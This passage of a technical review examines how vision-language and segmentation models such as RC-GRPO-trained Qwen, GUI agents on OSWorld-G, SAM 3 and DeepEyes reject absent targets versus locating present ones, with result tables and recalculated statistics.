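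Refusing is also easier to learn than drawing an accurate box, since it takes only one fixed phrase. The method therefore multiplies the advantages for absent targets by a factor α, which Yang and colleagues set to 0.5. In the example with seven boxes and one "none", the advantages shrink to −0.19 for each box and +1.32 for "none".

The penalty and the scaling mainly change how much evidence the model needs before it gives a box. Suppose a model puts the probability that the target is present at π, and its best box has a 70% chance of being good if it is. A box earns 0.7π on average and "none" earns 1 − 2π, so a box is the better choice when π is above 0.37. Without the penalty, the cut-off would be 0.59. Counting absent targets at half weight lowers it to about 0.23. (This ignores the rescaling within each group, so the exact cut-offs will differ.)

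In a further stage, the model has to explain its refusals. A refusal alone earns 0.2, naming the part of the description that is wrong adds 0.5, and naming what the picture shows instead, such as "in front of" rather than "behind", adds 0.3.

### What better rejection cost

The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results on FineCops-Ref before and after each kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Here, one answer in each pair was a box and the other was "none", and either could be the preferred one.

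| Training | Present targets located | Absent targets rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 73.6% | 5.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.1% | 95.4% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% |
| RC-GRPO, both stages | 69.6% | 61.1% |

RC-GRPO reduced this model's trade-off between rejecting absent targets and locating present ones, but didn't remove it. The rejection rate for absent targets rose by 56 points, and accuracy in locating present targets fell by 4. RC-GRPO also rejected fewer absent targets than the other three methods, so part of its advantage on present targets comes from refusing less often.

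The factor α moves the model along this trade-off. These are the results after the first stage:

| α | Present targets located | Absent targets rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 73.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.8 | 62.7% | 70.8% |
| 1.0 | 60.9% | 74.5% |

With α at 0.2, the model's rejection rate was 14 points higher than the base model's, with no loss of location accuracy. Further gains in rejection reduced location accuracy by increasing amounts. The amount of training data also mattered. With 5,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the same method located 64.2% and rejected 69.5%, so even with α fixed, a model's location accuracy and rejection rate are hard to predict.

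Ranking models by overall precision, which pools present and absent targets, depends on how often the target is present. FineCops-Ref has three present targets for every absent one, and on that mix RC-GRPO has the highest overall precision of the methods Yang and colleagues compare, at 67.4% against 62.5% for GRPO. They say that a higher overall precision indicates a "strictly superior" model, but the published rates imply that GRPO would give more correct answers than RC-GRPO wherever fewer than about 60% of requests had a present target. A robot searching a building, where most images don't contain the target, would be better off with GRPO, which refuses more often.

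The paper also describes the model after supervised fine-tuning as rejecting indiscriminately, which is too strong for this test. Randomly replacing the base model's boxes with "none" until it located only 30.1% of present targets would make it reject about 61% of absent ones, whereas the fine-tuned model rejected 95.4%. The description fits better on gRefCOCO, the benchmark that introduced descriptions without a matching object, where the fine-tuned model rejected only 12.8%. It seems to have learned something specific to FineCops-Ref's altered descriptions. RC-GRPO rejected between 62% and 72% in the three parts of gRefCOCO.

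The argument that ordinary GRPO stalls also needs qualifying. In this experiment, plain GRPO reached a rejection rate of 80.0%, and its problem was rejecting too much. Removing the forced "none" from the first stage of RC-GRPO lowered location accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.0% and the rejection rate only from 59.5% to 58.4%. The base model already rejected 5.3% of absent targets, which may have been enough for learning to start. Forcing could matter more for a model like MiniCPM-V-4.6, which rejected 1.0%, but Yang and colleagues don't report results for that model without it. With the full method, its rejection rate rose to 53.8%, while its location accuracy fell from 61.8% to 52.8%.

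DPO was fragile. In one variant, Yang and colleagues used the model's own misplaced boxes as the rejected answers, and location accuracy fell to 0.6%. Their explanation is that boxes were now among the rejected answers for both present and absent targets, so the model could reduce its loss by making every box less likely.

### A newer model with less of a trade-off

Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer and smaller model, rejected 58.3% of FineCops-Ref's absent targets before this training. RC-GRPO raised that to 71.3%. Its accuracy on present targets, calculated from the overall scores, rose from about 65% to 67%. Training can therefore improve rejection without reducing location accuracy, as it did for this model on this test.

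Larger models are not always better at rejecting absent targets. Qwen3-VL-235B, from the same family, located about 76% of the present targets in FineCops-Ref but rejected only 51.6% of the absent ones. The two models' results on this benchmark fit the idea that getting better at locating targets leads to more false claims. But on the main part of gRefCOCO, the larger model did worse on both present and absent targets, rejecting 65.7% of the absent ones compared with 77.2% for the smaller model.

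Rejection rates also depend heavily on the set of absent targets. Ferret rejected 2.0% of the absent people in HumanRef but 44 to 49% of the absent targets in gRefCOCO.

Using RC-GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to refuse barely changed its score on POPE's yes/no questions, from 83.6% to 83.7%. Yang and colleagues take this as reassurance that the training does no harm. But the base model answered most of these questions about presence correctly, while almost never refusing to draw a box when the object was absent. POPE's questions are easier because they ask only about kinds of object, but a gap this large suggests that the model often had some evidence of absence and didn't use it when asked for a box.

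### Buttons that are not on the screen

When a model operates a computer, a false location leads to a mistaken click. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSWorld-G, which tests whether models can find the right place on a screenshot to carry out an instruction. Of its 564 instructions, 54 are infeasible, such as one to open Firefox when it appears nowhere on the screen. An agent that opens another program instead may do something it can't undo.

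*MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Jung and colleagues, 2025) collected all but two of the rejection rates in the next table, mostly from Xie and colleagues' results. GTA1-7B's rate comes from *GroundGUI* (2026), and Operator's comes from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026). The accuracies come from Kwak and colleagues' own runs, except for Seed1.5-VL's, which comes from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*. The accuracies cover the whole benchmark, so they mostly measure how well models locate targets. The 95% intervals were calculated for this report.

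| Model | Overall accuracy | Infeasible instructions rejected | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% | 38.9% (21 of 54) | 27–52% |
| Seed1.5-VL | 62.9% | 18.5% (10 of 54) | 10–31% |
| JEDI-7B | 51.4% | 7.4% (4 of 54) | 3–18% |
| GTA1-7B | 56.2% | 0% | 0–7% |
| Operator | 32.3% | 0% | 0–7% |

The five models show no consistent trade-off between locating things and rejecting infeasible instructions. Gemini was the worst at locating and the best at rejecting, but Seed1.5-VL had the highest accuracy and the second-highest rejection rate, and Operator did badly on both. There were only 54 infeasible instructions, so the difference in rejection rate between Seed1.5-VL and JEDI-7B could be chance, although Gemini's lead over JEDI-7B is too large for that. A model may also score 0% because it outputs only coordinates and has no way to refuse.

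JEDI-7B is the most puzzling case, because Xie and colleagues trained it to refuse. They made more than 2.6 million refusal examples by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots, but the model still rejected only four of the 54. RexSeek learned to reject more than half of HumanRef's absent people from 13,310 examples, and RC-GRPO used 1,000 examples. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the type of example probably matters more than the number of examples. A spreadsheet instruction paired with a picture of a music player is easy to recognize as wrong, while a model has to check the icons on an ordinary desktop to know whether it can open Firefox.

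### Asking first whether the button exists

Kwak and colleagues, who work at Samsung SDS, published MEGA-GUI in November 2025. Their system splits the task between several models, and before it looks for a location, it asks Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the instruction is possible on the current screen. The answer has to be yes or no. (A model can also have such a decision built in, as Meta's segmentation model SAM 3 does.)

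This check rejected 68.5% of the infeasible instructions (37 of 54), compared with 38.9% when Gemini had to give a location or refuse in a single step. It also wrongly rejected 3.3% of the feasible ones, or about 17 across the whole benchmark. The 95% interval for the 68.5% figure is 55 to 79%, so the true rejection rate is uncertain, but the improvement over 38.9% is probably real.

They credit the improvement to making the model reason before it decides. Their own comparison of prompts suggests another explanation:

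| Prompt for the check | Infeasible rejected | Feasible wrongly rejected | d′ (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no only | 68.5% | 6.3% | 2.0 |
| Reasoning, then yes or no | 72.2% | 9.9% | 1.9 |
| Reasoning, with a rule to answer yes on any sign of feasibility | 68.5% | 3.3% | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, with the screenshot enlarged to twice its size | 78.0% | 5.3% | 2.4 |

The plain yes/no question, with no reasoning, already rejected 68.5%, so most of the gain seems to come from asking about presence separately. The version with reasoning and a rule favoring yes roughly halved the number of feasible instructions the check wrongly stopped. The differences in d′ are small given a standard error of about 0.2, so it isn't clear that any of the prompts made Gemini better at telling feasible instructions from infeasible ones.

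### Results from 2026

In more recent OSWorld-G results, models still range from rejecting none of the infeasible instructions to rejecting more than half. The table combines figures from *Mobile-Agent-v3.5*, which introduced the GUI-Owl-1.5 models, *GroundGUI* and the *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026). The overall scores in these sources include the infeasible instructions, so the location accuracy here is calculated for only the 510 feasible ones.

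| Model | Feasible located (calculated) | Infeasible rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GTA1-32B | 72% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 68% | 42.6% |
| Step-GUI-4B | 67% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 67% | 35.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 66% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63% | 1.9% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-2B | 53% | 53.7% |

Four of these models located between 66% and 68% of the feasible targets, yet their rejection rates run from 0% to 70.4%. A location score in that range says almost nothing about whether a model will refuse. (The GUI-Owl figures are for the versions that answer directly. The 32B version that reasons first rejected only 5.6%.)

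A model can also get better at locating targets without getting better at rejecting infeasible instructions. In *RISE* (2026), further training raised GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's overall accuracy from 69.3% to 75.2% on a version of OSWorld-G with clearer instructions. The model rejected 23 of the 54 infeasible instructions both before and after this training.

A larger test from September 2026 reduces the uncertainty that comes with 54 items. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, tested ten models on 1,800 feasible instructions and 874 that conflict with what the screen shows, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. Two AI models wrote the conflicting instructions, and human annotators checked them. The correct response is to end the task. The researchers then repeated the test with a prompt that told the model to check whether the instruction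 was feasible before acting. Here are six of the ten:

| Model | Feasible done correctly | Impossible stopped | Feasible, with the prompt | Impossible, with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.2% | 0.2% | 84.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 7.4% | 76.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 1.1% | 76.2% | 48.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 2.0% | 73.8% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.2% | 13.2% | 73.2% | 42.2% |
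| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 11.5% | 67.2% | 42.2% |

Of the ten models, AgentCPM-GUI was the best at feasible tasks and the worst at stopping. Across all ten, however, the rank correlation between the two abilities is only −0.3, which could easily be due to chance. A model that failed to stop did not always make a false click, since it could also scroll or type.

The prompt raised the share of impossible instructions that GPT-5 stopped from 1.1% to 48.4% without changing its accuracy on feasible ones, so the model must already have been able to recognize many of the conflicts. Huang and colleagues found that some agents mentioned a conflict in their reasoning and then clicked anyway. For general-purpose models like GPT-5, a large part of the problem seems to be a strong tendency to act. *VenusBench-GD* (2025), another test of finding things on screens, similarly argues that models fail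 to refuse because they rely too much on the instruction and check it too little against the picture.

The prompt had little effect on AgentCPM-GUI and UI-Venus, which specialize in operating screens. But UI-Venus, at least, could also detect more conflicts than its actions suggest. Huang and colleagues compared its internal activations for 600 pairs of feasible and impossible instructions to find patterns that distinguish the two. When such a pattern appeared during the test, they changed the activations in a direction that makes ending the task more likely. Together with the prompt, this raised UI-Venus's rate of stopping on impossible instructions to 66.6%, while its accuracy on feasible ones fell by about 3 points, to 71.4%. The same two AI models wrote the impossible instructions for both the 600 pairs and the test, so some of the improvement may come from recognizing their writing style.

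## Deciding presence separately from location: SAM 3

Gemini rejected more infeasible instructions when a separate prompt was used to check whether the button existed before any attempt to locate it. SAM 3 (Segment Anything Model 3), which Meta released in November 2025, separates these two steps within the model itself. Given a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", this vision model outlines every matching object in an image or short video. It doesn't answer questions or handle long descriptions such as "the man to the left of the bus", but a chat model can use it as a tool.

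Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAM 3* that recognizing a concept and locating it can interfere with each other, because recognition needs context from the whole image, while drawing a box or outline is a local task. Making the same component do both is therefore counterproductive, in their view. If they are right, some of the false claims other models make may result from how those models combine the two jobs.

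### 200 queries and one presence token

SAM 3 encodes the image and the phrase, then combines them so that the image features depend on the phrase. It searches these features using 200 learned vectors called queries. Each query proposes one candidate object, with a box, a mask and a score for how well the candidate matches the phrase. Another learned vector, the presence token, produces a single probability that anything in the image matches the phrase.

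The final score of each candidate is the product of the two:

$$P(\text{match}_i) = P(\text{match}_i \mid \text{concept present}) \times P(\text{concept present})$$

SAM 3 outputs a candidate's mask if this product is at least 0.5. Here is an invented example with the phrase "red umbrella":

| Photo | Candidate | Query score | Presence | Product | Mask? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only a blue umbrella | the blue umbrella | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.14 | no |
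| Two red umbrellas | one in full view | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 | yes |
| Two red umbrellas | one behind a boat | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 | yes |

In the photo with only a blue umbrella, a query finds a strong local match, but the low presence probability brings its final score below the 0.5 threshold. Because a query score can't exceed 1, any presence probability below 0.5 rules out every candidate in the image. A moderate one removes only the weaker candidates. If the presence probability in the other photo were 0.70, SAM 3 would lose the umbrella behind the boat (final score 0.42) and keep the one in full view (0.63).

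The presence token can't correct a mistake about one object in an image that contains the concept. If the prompt is "red umbrella" and a photo shows a red umbrella and a blue one, the presence probability should be high, and only a low score for the blue umbrella's query can stop SAM 3 from outlining it too.

Meta trained SAM 3's presence token on images with and without the concept, but trained the queries' match scores only on images that contain it. Training only on such images leaves other grounding models unable to output "none". It does less harm in SAM 3 because the queries don't have to produce that output.

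### How the benchmark scores the two abilities

Carion and colleagues also built a benchmark called SA-Co (Segment Anything with Concepts). Its most carefully labelled part, SA-Co/Gold, has about 169,000 pairs of an image and a phrase, and in 84% of them the phrase describes something that isn't in the image. Three people annotated each of the remaining pairs, since people often disagree about what a phrase covers. The benchmark scores a model's output against the closest of the three annotations.

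The location score, pmF1 (positive micro F1), uses only the images that contain the concept. A predicted mask counts as a true positive (TP) if its IoU with a true mask reaches a threshold τ. Other predictions are false positives (FP) and unmatched true masks are false negatives (FN). The score pools these counts over all the images and averages over ten values of τ, from 0.50 to 0.95:

$$\mathrm{pmF}_1 = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{\tau} \frac{2\,TP_\tau}{2\,TP_\tau + FP_\tau + FN_\tau}$$

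For presence, the benchmark checks only whether the model output any mask for the image, however bad. It summarizes the hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

In this formula the letters count whole images, and TN stands for correct rejections. MCC is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for answers unrelated to the truth, and −1 if every answer is wrong. The benchmark's main measure, cgF1 (classification-gated F1), multiplies the two scores:

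$$\mathrm{cgF}_1 = 100 \times \mathrm{pmF}_1 \times \mathrm{MCC}$$

Suppose two systems each have a location score of 65% and process 1,000 pairs, 200 of them with the concept present. Each outputs a mask for 180 of those 200. System A also outputs one for 40 of the 800 pairs where the concept is absent, and System B outputs one for 240.

| | Location (pmF1) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | MCC | Combined (cgF1) |
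| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 65% | 90% | 5% | 0.82 | 53 |
| System B | 65% | 90% | 30% | 0.49 | 32 |

A conventional grounding test, with only present targets, would rate them the same.

MCC also has drawbacks. It depends on the mix of trials, so System B would score 0.61 if half the pairs had the concept. It also combines sensitivity and the leaning towards yes in one number. On a test with SA-Co/Gold's mix, an MCC of 0.82 could mean 93% hits with 5% false alarms, or 76% hits with 1% false alarms (both calculated). Carion and colleagues don't give the separate rates, so SAM 3's false-alarm rate on its own benchmark is unknown.

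### What the presence head and the hard negatives contributed

To measure what the presence head (the token and the small network that reads it) adds, Carion and colleagues trained a version of SAM 3 without it:

| | Location (pmF1) | Presence (MCC) | Combined (cgF1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without presence head | 65.4 | 0.77 | 50.7 |
| With presence head | 63.4 | 0.82 | 52.2 |

Presence judgement improved, but the location score, pmF1, fell by two points. Separating the two jobs was supposed to help the queries locate objects. The score most likely fell because pmF1 also depends on presence judgement. When the presence token wrongly blocks an image, every object in it counts as missed, however well the queries located it.

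In another experiment, they replaced SAM 3's presence probability with one from a separate "verifier", a version of the multimodal model Llama 3.2 that they had trained to judge whether any matching object still lacked a box. SAM 3's candidates stayed the same, but pmF1 rose from 65.9 to 70.8 and MCC from 0.82 to 0.86. Better judgement about presence alone can therefore add about five points to the "location" score.

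A comparison of two versions that both have a presence token gives somewhat better evidence for interference. In one, the match scores were trained only on images that contain the concept. In the other, they were also trained to be low when the concept was absent, as in most detectors of this type. This extra training lowered the location score from 65.5 to 64.2 and didn't improve presence judgement (0.82 against 0.81). The result is in the direction expected from the designers' argument, but the difference is small and the paper gives only one result per version.

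The training data had a much larger effect. SAM 3's hard negatives are phrases for something absent from the image but easily confused with something in it. The researchers generated candidates from phrases that did fit the image. One method looked up related concepts in a large catalogue, where "Siamese cat" leads to neighbors such as "tabby cat" and "Chihuahua". The other used a language model to suggest things that look similar. The researchers kept a candidate only if the current version of SAM 3 responded to it by drawing masks that overlapped the real object.

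HumanRef's filter did nearly the opposite, removing any altered description that Molmo matched to someone. Carion and colleagues could keep such phrases because people or AI verifiers then checked that they didn't apply. In SAM 3's main training set, 88.5% of the 146 million image-phrase pairs are negative, compared with 13% of the descriptions in HumanRef's training set.

They tested the effect by varying the number of hard negatives per image:

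| Hard negatives per image | Location (pmF1) | Presence (MCC) | Combined (cgF1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.4 | 0.44 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 62.9 | 0.62 | 39.4 |
| 15 | 62.4 | 0.67 | 41.8 |
| 30 | 62.8 | 0.68 | 43.0 |

The version with 15 hard negatives per image has the same location score as the version with none, but its combined score is almost 50% higher. Most of that improvement came from the first five negatives.

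These were smaller, shorter training runs that skipped the stage in which SAM 3 learns to use its presence token. So hard negatives raised MCC by 0.24 without a trained presence head, while the presence head raised it by 0.05 in a model that had already trained on hard negatives. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since improving on 0.77 may be harder than improving on 0.44, but SAM 3's ability to reject absent concepts seems to come more from its training data than from its presence head.

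The two abilities can also improve together. When the researchers added their high-quality training set to a collection of existing ones, the location score rose from 50.4 to 64.0 and MCC rose from 0.46 to 0.71. Adding only part of the set gave intermediate results on both measures.

### Gemini and other models on the same test

The paper reports both scores for only one general-purpose multimodal language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table also includes an estimate of human performance and two detectors that take text prompts, DINO-X and the stronger version of OWLv2.

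| | Location (pmF1) | Presence (MCC) | Combined (cgF1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1 | 0.29 | 13.0 |
| DINO-X | 55.2 | 0.38 | 21.3 |
| OWLv2 | 42.0 | 0.57 | 24.6 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 0.82 | 54.1 |
| People | 77.0 | 0.94 | 72.8 |

Gemini was better than OWLv2 at outlining objects that were present but much worse at detecting when an object was absent. On images from Ego4D, a collection of first-person video, its location score was 32.4 but its MCC was 0.01, meaning that whether it drew a mask was almost unrelated to whether the object was present.

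Some of this may come from the prompt. Carion and colleagues took it from a public demonstration of Gemini's segmentation ability, and they didn't try asking first whether the object was present. Gemini 2.5 also dates from 2025, so these figures may not describe Google's current models.

Across the eight models with both scores on SA-Co/Gold, the rank correlation between location and presence is about +0.6 (calculated), or about +0.4 without SAM 3. With so few models, neither figure is firm, but they suggest there is no general trade-off between the two. OWLv2 looks like an exception, with worse location but better rejection.

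About 93% of the phrases in SA-Co/Gold also occur in SAM 3's training data, so its lead over the others partly reflects training on the benchmark's vocabulary.

### Aerial photographs

In *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above*, Dabaja and Celik (2026) tested SAM 3 on satellite and aerial images without further training. These images differ greatly from the ground-level photographs that make up most of the training data for such models.

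To test the presence probability alone, researchers gave SAM 3 the names of 30 kinds of scene, one at a time, for each of 10,000 images and took the name with the highest presence probability as its answer. This was right for 37.3% of the images, compared with 28.3% using the best query score and 38.7% using the product of the two. Guessing would be right for about 3%. The largest version of CLIP, an older model that matches whole images with text, reached 69.3%.

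SAM 3's presence probability identified 77% of the farmland images, while its query scores identified only 10%. For rivers, the presence probability identified 44% and the query scores 87%. A farm fills the whole picture, while a river has a clear outline, so these results are consistent with the idea that the presence probability uses the overall scene and the query scores use local shapes.

Low accuracy in this test doesn't always mean that SAM 3 misjudged presence. It got none of the 240 church images right, but it often labelled them as dense housing, commercial areas or parking lots, and some of those may have been in the picture beside the church.

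The researchers tested detection by asking SAM 3 to find 20 kinds of object in the DIOR collection of aerial images. SAM 3 scored 11.7 in average precision, which rates a model's full list of detections, ranked by confidence, from 0 to 100. When they used the correct labels to delete every detection of a kind of object not in the image, as a perfect presence check would, the score rose only to 13.1. On a similar test with masks, it rose from 11.9 to 12.7. Dabaja and Celik conclude that missed objects are a bigger problem than false detections.

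That seems right for average precision, but it doesn't mean false claims were rare. A model that finds few of the real objects scores low even if all its detections are correct, and low-confidence false detections hardly affect the score. The study doesn't report how often SAM 3 outputs a mask for an absent object at its normal threshold of 0.5. Its examples of false detections include airplanes in a field of windmills and basketball courts where there were only tennis courts.

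SAM 3 did far better when the researchers replaced the text prompt with a box around one real example in the same image, scoring 67.4 on DIOR. That score overstates its performance, because the example itself counts as a detection and, in this setup, the model processed only the kinds of object that were present. For airports, the score rose from 0 to 92, but many of those images probably contain only one airport, which the box had already marked. Still, a gap this large suggests that SAM 3 fails to connect words with how objects look from above more often than it fails to outline what it has recognized.

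### When the presence check blocks a correct match

SAM 3 can also miss an object because its presence probability is too low, even though other parts of the model have located the object. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) calls this the presence veto. Besides separate objects, SAM 3 can produce a map of all the pixels that match a phrase, and the paper examines this map before the presence probability is applied. In the table, "accepted" is the share of images for which SAM 3 output at least one object, and overlap is the IoU between the map and the correct region. The target was present in every image.

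| Images | Phrase | Accepted | Overlap of the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparent objects | "glass" | 93% | 0.88 |
| Transparent objects | "see-through object" | 1% | 0.84 |
| Camouflaged animals | the animal's name | 67% | 0.80 |
| Camouflaged animals | "camouflaged animal" | 6% | 0.77 |

The change in wording barely affected the map but completely changed the presence judgement. In all 18 such pairs that Wu and colleagues compared, SAM 3 accepted the plain noun more often than the descriptive phrase.

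They also set the presence probability to 1 and changed nothing else. For the phrase "camouflaged object", this raised the overlap of SAM 3's ordinary output from 0.01 to 0.47. The queries had found much of the right area, but the presence token had blocked it. This isn't a usable fix, because keeping the probability at 1 removes the model's main protection against detecting concepts that are absent.

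Phrases such as "camouflaged object" are also far from what Meta designed SAM 3 to handle. For ordinary names of things, the median acceptance rate was 99%. Because the target was always present, the experiment measures only misses. Wu and colleagues cite CAFE for the opposite error. In that test, which uses edited images, SAM 3 and other models often drew accurate masks for misleading phrases they should have rejected. If SAM 3 is too strict with some phrases and too lenient with others, no single threshold will correct both errors.

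Their own system, UNVEIL, separates the two jobs further. A presence module learns from images that verifiably lack the concept, and the researchers prevent its training from altering the part that produces the maps. When they removed this restriction, the system scored lower on 8 of the 15 test sets. That is only about half, so it is weak evidence that learning to judge presence makes locating the concept less accurate.

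The presence check has a smaller drawback when SAM 3 counts objects in everyday images. If a user asks how many dogs are in a picture that certainly contains dogs, the check can only remove correct answers. Carion and colleagues found that using it lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 89.3% on one test and from 86.3% to 85.2% on another, so they switch it off for counting.

The check also does little to prevent false detections in images that do contain the concept. In a test on pictures of apples, *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025) reports 2,074 false detections for SAM 3, many of them on leaves, branches and other apple-like regions. That is more than twice as many as any of three sizes of YOLO11, a detector that the researchers had trained on apples, though SAM 3 missed about as many apples (1,393) as they did. From the smallest YOLO11 to the largest, misses fell from 1,537 to 1,237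 while false detections rose from 663 to 903.

SAM 3 and its predecessor SAM 2 differed in a similar way on pictures of eyes. According to *Eye image segmentation using visual and concept prompts with Segment Anything Model* (2026), SAM 3 usually missed less of the pupil, iris and white of the eye than SAM 2, but had a higher false-alarm rate with visual prompts in every dataset. The presence token may have played no part in this, since SAM 3 sets the presence probability to 1 for visual prompts that pick out a single object in an image.

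## Models that reason at length or zoom in before answering

SAM 3 processes an image once and then outputs its masks. Many newer multimodal models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and some can also enlarge parts of the image. These extra steps might reduce false object claims by giving the model more chances to check, or increase them if the model relies more on its own text than on the image. The screen tests didn't settle this. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B gave far fewer rejections when it reasoned before answering, but reasoning made little difference to Gemini.

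### Eight reasoning models and the models they came from

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with Qwen2.5-VL, the ordinary multimodal model that other groups had trained further to make them. Across five perception tests, at sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, every reasoning model did worse overall than the Qwen2.5-VL model of the same size. The main text plots these gaps but doesn't give exact numbers for them.

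The kind of training affected results on four perception tests. Qwen2.5-VL did best, followed by models trained only with reinforcement learning, and models that first learned to imitate written-out reasoning did worst. Liu and colleagues also assembled RH-Bench, which has 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. On the perception questions, the four 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62%, and the two that had also learned by imitation averaged 57% (both calculated). Those two also wrote more, about 175 tokens (short pieces of text) per perception question compared with 120 for the other four.

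These results concern visual errors in general more than false object claims. None of the five tests is devoted to absent objects, and the paper gives no separate result for questions about them. MMHAL-Bench includes some questions about things that are not in the image, MMVP covers details that distinguish similar images, VMCBench and MMEvalPro are broad multiple-choice tests, and Bingo covers errors caused by bias or misleading context. In one of the paper's examples, a reasoning model misses one person, counting three where there are four. The study therefore shows that these reasoning models perceived less accurately, but not that their false-alarm rates rose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models built from Qwen2.5-VL may not represent other families.

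### Making the reasoning longer or shorter

Comparing different models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the training that produced it. Liu and colleagues therefore also varied the length of the reasoning within each of five models. They did this in three ways: capping the number of tokens, adding the word "Wait" to make the model continue, and changing the model's internal activations. For the last method, they averaged the activations separately for long and short answers at each layer and took the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations lengthens the reasoning, and subtracting a multiple shortens it.

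Accuracy usually rose with reasoning length at first and then fell. It peaked at short or moderate lengths on perception questions, while mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning. Models forced to leave their reasoning empty did worse on both kinds of question than at their normal length. Some reasoning therefore helped these models perceive, and skipping it did not restore the accuracy they had lost. This suggests that the training itself caused part of the loss, although an empty reasoning section also differs from the examples the models were trained on.

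The researchers also found that the reasoning model gave less attention to the image than Qwen2.5-VL did, especially in its deeper layers, and more to the user's instruction. Longer reasoning reduced attention to the image further. Some of this further decline occurs because attention weights add up to 1 and a longer text divides them among more tokens, but that does not explain the shift towards the instruction. The experiments with the caption verifier also showed that attention totals do not reliably indicate false claims.

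To combine the two abilities in one number, Liu and colleagues proposed RH-AUC. They measure reasoning accuracy R and perception accuracy H at several reasoning lengths, rescale both to run from 0 to 1, sort the points by R and compute the area under the curve:

$$\text{RH-AUC} = \sum_i \frac{(R_{i+1} - R_i)\,(H_{i+1} + H_i)}{2}$$

Ocean-R1-7B had the highest RH-AUC, 0.63, and two models shared the lowest, 0.46. The measure has a serious weakness if scores are rescaled separately for each model, as the paper seems to imply. As reasoning improves from 0 to 1, the area is 0.5 whether perception falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 or rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, so a pure trade-off and a pure joint gain get the same score. The rescaling also discards a model's absolute accuracy. ThinkLite-VL-7B beat Ocean-R1-3B by about 10 points on perception and 5 on reasoning, but its RH-AUC was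 slightly lower (0.52 against 0.53).

Among the six 7B models, reasoning accuracy and perception accuracy have a rank correlation of about +0.5 (calculated), so the plain accuracies give no evidence that stronger reasoning weakens perception. Perception accuracy falls as answers get longer, with a correlation of about −0.9, but six models are too few to show whether length is the cause.

### DeepEyes: learning to zoom

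A small object may occupy so few pixels that a model can't recognize it from the whole image. The V* benchmark tests this with 191 questions about the attributes and positions of small objects in high-resolution photos. In *DeepEyes*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on such details. The model writes the coordinates of a box, and a program crops and enlarges that region and adds the result to the model's input. The model can then zoom in again or answer.

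The training used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that also appeared in the experiments on rejecting absent targets. Each attempt τ earned the reward

$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{acc}} > 0]\,R_{\text{tool}}$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and a correct format. The third adds a bonus for zooming in at least once, but only if the answer is correct.

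Accuracy on V* rose from 71.2% to 90.1%. Zheng and colleagues report that overall accuracy on POPE rose from 85.9% to 87.7%, and conclude that the training substantially reduces hallucination. But accuracy across the three versions of POPE averaged 86.5% before training, not 85.9%, so the gain is closer to 1.2 points. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 91.8% for random absent objects and from 86.5% to 87.5% for popular ones, but fell from 85.9% to 84.0% for adversarial ones.

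The three versions share their questions about present objects, so they have the same hit rate. If that rate stayed the same, the false-alarm rate fell by 9.2 points for random objects and rose by 3.8 points for adversarial ones. Each one-point rise in the hit rate would add a point to both changes. So unless the hit rate fell by at least 3.8 points, DeepEyes made more false claims about the most tempting absent objects. This is the reverse of the pattern in Geigle and colleagues' models, which had probably become less inclined to answer yes, while DeepEyes probably became more inclined to.

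Zooming may not explain much of the improvement on V*. Zheng and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same data to reason in words alone, and it scored 88.5%. Zooming mattered far more on HR-Bench 8K, a test with larger images, where the words-only copy scored 60.8% and DeepEyes scored 72.6%.

### Reporting a target in a crop that doesn't contain it

An answer can be right even if the model misdescribes what it found when it zoomed in. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting each model choose its first crop for a V* question, then replacing that crop with one centered on the target or with a random one that didn't contain it. Another AI model judged whether the next step of reasoning treated the target as visible in the crop. Its judgements matched human annotators' 95.6% of the time on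 a sample of replaced crops.

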